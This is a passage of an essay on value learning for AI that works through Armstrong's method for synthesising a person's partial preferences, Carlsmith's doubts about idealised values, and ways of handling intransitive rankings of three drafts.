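Preferring simpler explanations does not rule these pairs out. Any pair that fits can be used to compute π, so it cannot be much simpler than π itself. The three pairs above add only a few fixed instructions to π, so they are almost as simple as any pair that fits can be. The true explanation has to describe the person's biases and wants separately, and may well be longer.

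The theorem proves that simplicity can't be relied on to reject the absurd pairs. It doesn't prove that simplicity always favours them, because "almost" allows for a constant that depends on the language used to write the explanations. More observations of behaviour don't help, because π already covers every situation.

An AI that sees the cycle among the drafts therefore can't tell from the votes which comparison was the mistake. Fewest-reversals repair picks one by assuming that errors are independent and rarer than correct answers. That assumption may be reasonable, but it doesn't come from the votes.

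### Armstrong's proposal to build a preference

Armstrong's response is to construct a preference instead of trying to discover one. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the division of labour: the AI does most of the inference, and people supply the assumptions and the method. The proposal has five steps:

1. Collect partial preferences. Each compares situations that differ in one respect, as the person pictures them, such as being rich instead of poor. They come from the person's mental models, which gives the AI evidence beyond behaviour.
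2. Fill gaps by asking, or predicting the answers to, hypothetical questions short enough not to talk the person into anything.
3. Group similar preferences and extend them to new cases.
4. Combine them into one utility function.
5. Let the person's meta-preferences, meaning preferences about their own preferences, change the weights or even the method.

For the fourth step, Armstrong's *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* uses a form of least squares. If a partial preference has weight w, the method tries to place the preferred option w units above the other. It chooses the utilities U that minimise

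Σ w × [w − (U(preferred) − U(other))]².

The weight appears twice because it measures both how much better one option is and how much the person cares about getting the order right. Armstrong thinks people usually care more about the order when the difference between the options is larger. But someone can care a great deal about a small difference in accuracy.

With the winning margins of 8, 4 and 2 as weights, the formula ties B and C and puts A six units above both, whereas ordinary least squares puts C above B. Suppose the person has a meta-preference that accuracy should decide, which adds its own weight to the preference for C over A.

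| Weight of the meta-preference | Total weight of C over A | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | A, then B and C tied |
| 3 | 5 | A, C, B |
| 4 | 6 | C, A, B |

The top-ranked draft changes between weights of 3 and 4, so the result depends on how precisely the AI can measure the strength of a person's views about their own views.

Meta-preferences can be much more drastic. *Full toy model for preference learning* describes a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins and also has preferences about where they sit on a conveyor belt. One meta-preference, that only the bins should matter, removes the belt preferences. Another reduces the weight of each preference by the standard deviation of the robot's answers, so that inconsistent answers count for less. A person could also want their own inconsistent answers to count for less, in which case an AI that discounted them would be following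 that person's wishes.

### Where the choices and the order enter

Armstrong openly makes normative choices, such as locating preferences in mental models and favouring a utility function because it is more stable than inconsistent preferences. Smaller choices can also affect the result. When no comparison links two groups of options, his formula gives both groups the same average utility. In the toy model, this gives some eggs on the belt a positive value, although the robot regards every step along the belt as bad.

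The choice of questions matters too. Armstrong's earlier *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* considers someone who has never thought about liposuction. They would oppose it if the description began with lazy people cheating, and accept it if it began with efficient people optimising. He proposes averaging over futures in which the person forms a view without undue influence from the AI. But he doesn't specify which futures qualify, and that choice would decide the answer.

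The order in which the AI processes values matters when meta-preferences conflict. In the earlier scheme, the AI goes through a person's values one at a time. It adjusts each value's weight according to the values it has already processed, and never lets the weight fall below zero. Suppose the person has two meta-preferences, each with weight 4, that fully reject each other. One is that accuracy should settle the matter, and the other is that no rule should override their impression of a draft.

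If the AI processes the accuracy rule first, the rule keeps its weight and cancels the other, and the ranking is C, A, B. If it starts with the person's trust in impressions, the accuracy rule disappears, and the ranking is A, with B and C tied. Armstrong avoids choosing an order by averaging the weights over all possible orders. The accuracy rule then has a weight of 2, and the later formula gives the ranking A, C, B, which neither order produced.

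Armstrong's later proposal mostly avoids the problem by requiring each meta-preference to refer only to those below it, but it has no complete solution for those that refer to each other. He hopes such details won't matter much, since he wants an adequate result rather than an ideal one. For example, a strong wish not to be lonely should survive almost any reasonable way of combining a person's preferences. This argument is persuasive about avoiding disasters, but not about choosing between the drafts, because small changes in method alter which one wins.

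### Idealised selves who disagree

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith doubts that longer reflection would settle such questions. A person might learn more, think for a thousand years or debate with others, and each procedure could lead to different values. The person's present attitudes may not make any one procedure authoritative. Asking an idealised self to choose the procedure doesn't help, because someone must first decide how to idealise that self. Carlsmith concludes that people may at some point have to decide what to value, without an existing answer to discover.

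This is compatible with Armstrong's hope, since many endpoints could all be acceptable, but it makes drift from the person harder to define. Suppose equally good reflection could lead someone to rank three options either A, B, C or C, A, B. If drift means the distance to the nearest endpoint, a repair that returns either ranking has no drift. If it means the distance to the farthest endpoint, each of these rankings has a drift of two reversed pairs, and the best repair is A, C, B, which is one reversed pair from each but which no amount of reflection would lead the person to endorse.

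For some people, different ways of reflecting may lead to the same preferences, and a clear slip will usually look like a mistake under any of them. Carlsmith's argument matters most for judgements that depend on context, where more thought can raise more considerations without showing how to weigh them.

### Acting without knowing the answer

One way to prevent contradictions is to impose the axioms of coherent preference while collecting the preferences. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the interface would record A over C without asking. Rodemann and colleagues give a reason for setting requirements in advance in *The Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025), where they warn that fitting AI to observed behaviour can introduce statistical biases. They suggest "prescriptive" alignment as one alternative.

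The strongest argument for imposing axioms is that developers commit to them publicly before seeing any answers, so nobody can later pick which inconvenient judgement to overrule. Most people in the Ohio reconciliation experiment also accepted transitivity when they saw it stated as a rule. But the interface would hide the conflict between a person's preferences, and the order of questions would determine the ranking. If the person answers with their majority preferences, asking about A and B and then B and C produces the ranking A, B, C, and the person might never get to say that C avoids A's error. Starting with B and C and then asking about C and A produces B, C, A.

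Another approach is to keep intransitive preferences as they are. Someone offered cake at the front and fruit at the back may see a different choice from someone offered the reverse. Infante and colleagues argue that decision theory can't determine which descriptions count as the same option. They also note that people might want others to respect their choices even when they know those choices depend on context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a person's values may be incommensurable, with no common scale for a utility function to capture.

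Leaving the cycle unrepaired works well for an assistant when options come in pairs. A user who asks whether to send A or C can get C, and one who asks about A and B can get A. But it doesn't determine which is best when the user asks about all three.

A more cautious approach is to keep every coherent version of the person's preferences that the evidence allows and act only where those versions agree. Thoma defends a rule of this kind by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They discard choices that rest on a clear misunderstanding of the options, then rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The rule's main advantage is that it leaves a preference undecided when the evidence doesn't settle it, so an economist can't present an arbitrary repair as the person's own view.

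The rule ranks none of the drafts on the thirty judgements, because each draft won at least once in every pair. If B's single win over A turned out to be a misreading, A would rank above B, and the other two pairs would stay unranked. The assistant could then rule out B but would have no basis for choosing between A and C. Requiring complete agreement protects people from being overruled, but one unexplained slip can then block a 9-to-1 preference.

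The assistant could instead ask the person about the conflict. The best reason to ask is that the person can supply what the record lacks, including a refusal to rank the options or the reason for a judgement. Armstrong also notes that many people would reject any account of their values computed by a machine, simply because a machine produced it. Taking part in the process might reduce that resistance.

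Leonard Savage developed the axioms that the Allais choices violate, but he first made those choices himself. He then asked himself whether he would exchange a certain $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his choice between the two gambles with low probabilities and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues point out that he had only added a third judgement and trusted it more than the others. A third question with low probabilities might well have led him to the opposite conclusion.

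Asking people to resolve a conflict between their preferences may also create a new preference rather than reveal an existing one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that making a choice can change what people prefer, most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. The question is therefore most likely to change the preferences of people with the least settled views, whose conflicts most need an answer.

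Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern how AI systems influence preferences over time instead of treating preferences as fixed targets. They want people's values to remain coherent, but also to be endorsed on reflection, based on sound information, and protected from manipulation, and to leave people able to act when uncertain.

These aims can conflict. Talking the person out of the 6-to-4 result would achieve coherence fastest, but would leave them poorly informed if the assistant didn't mention the factual error. Telling them about the error and letting them choose between A and C would leave the cycle in the record, but they would get the draft they chose with that knowledge.
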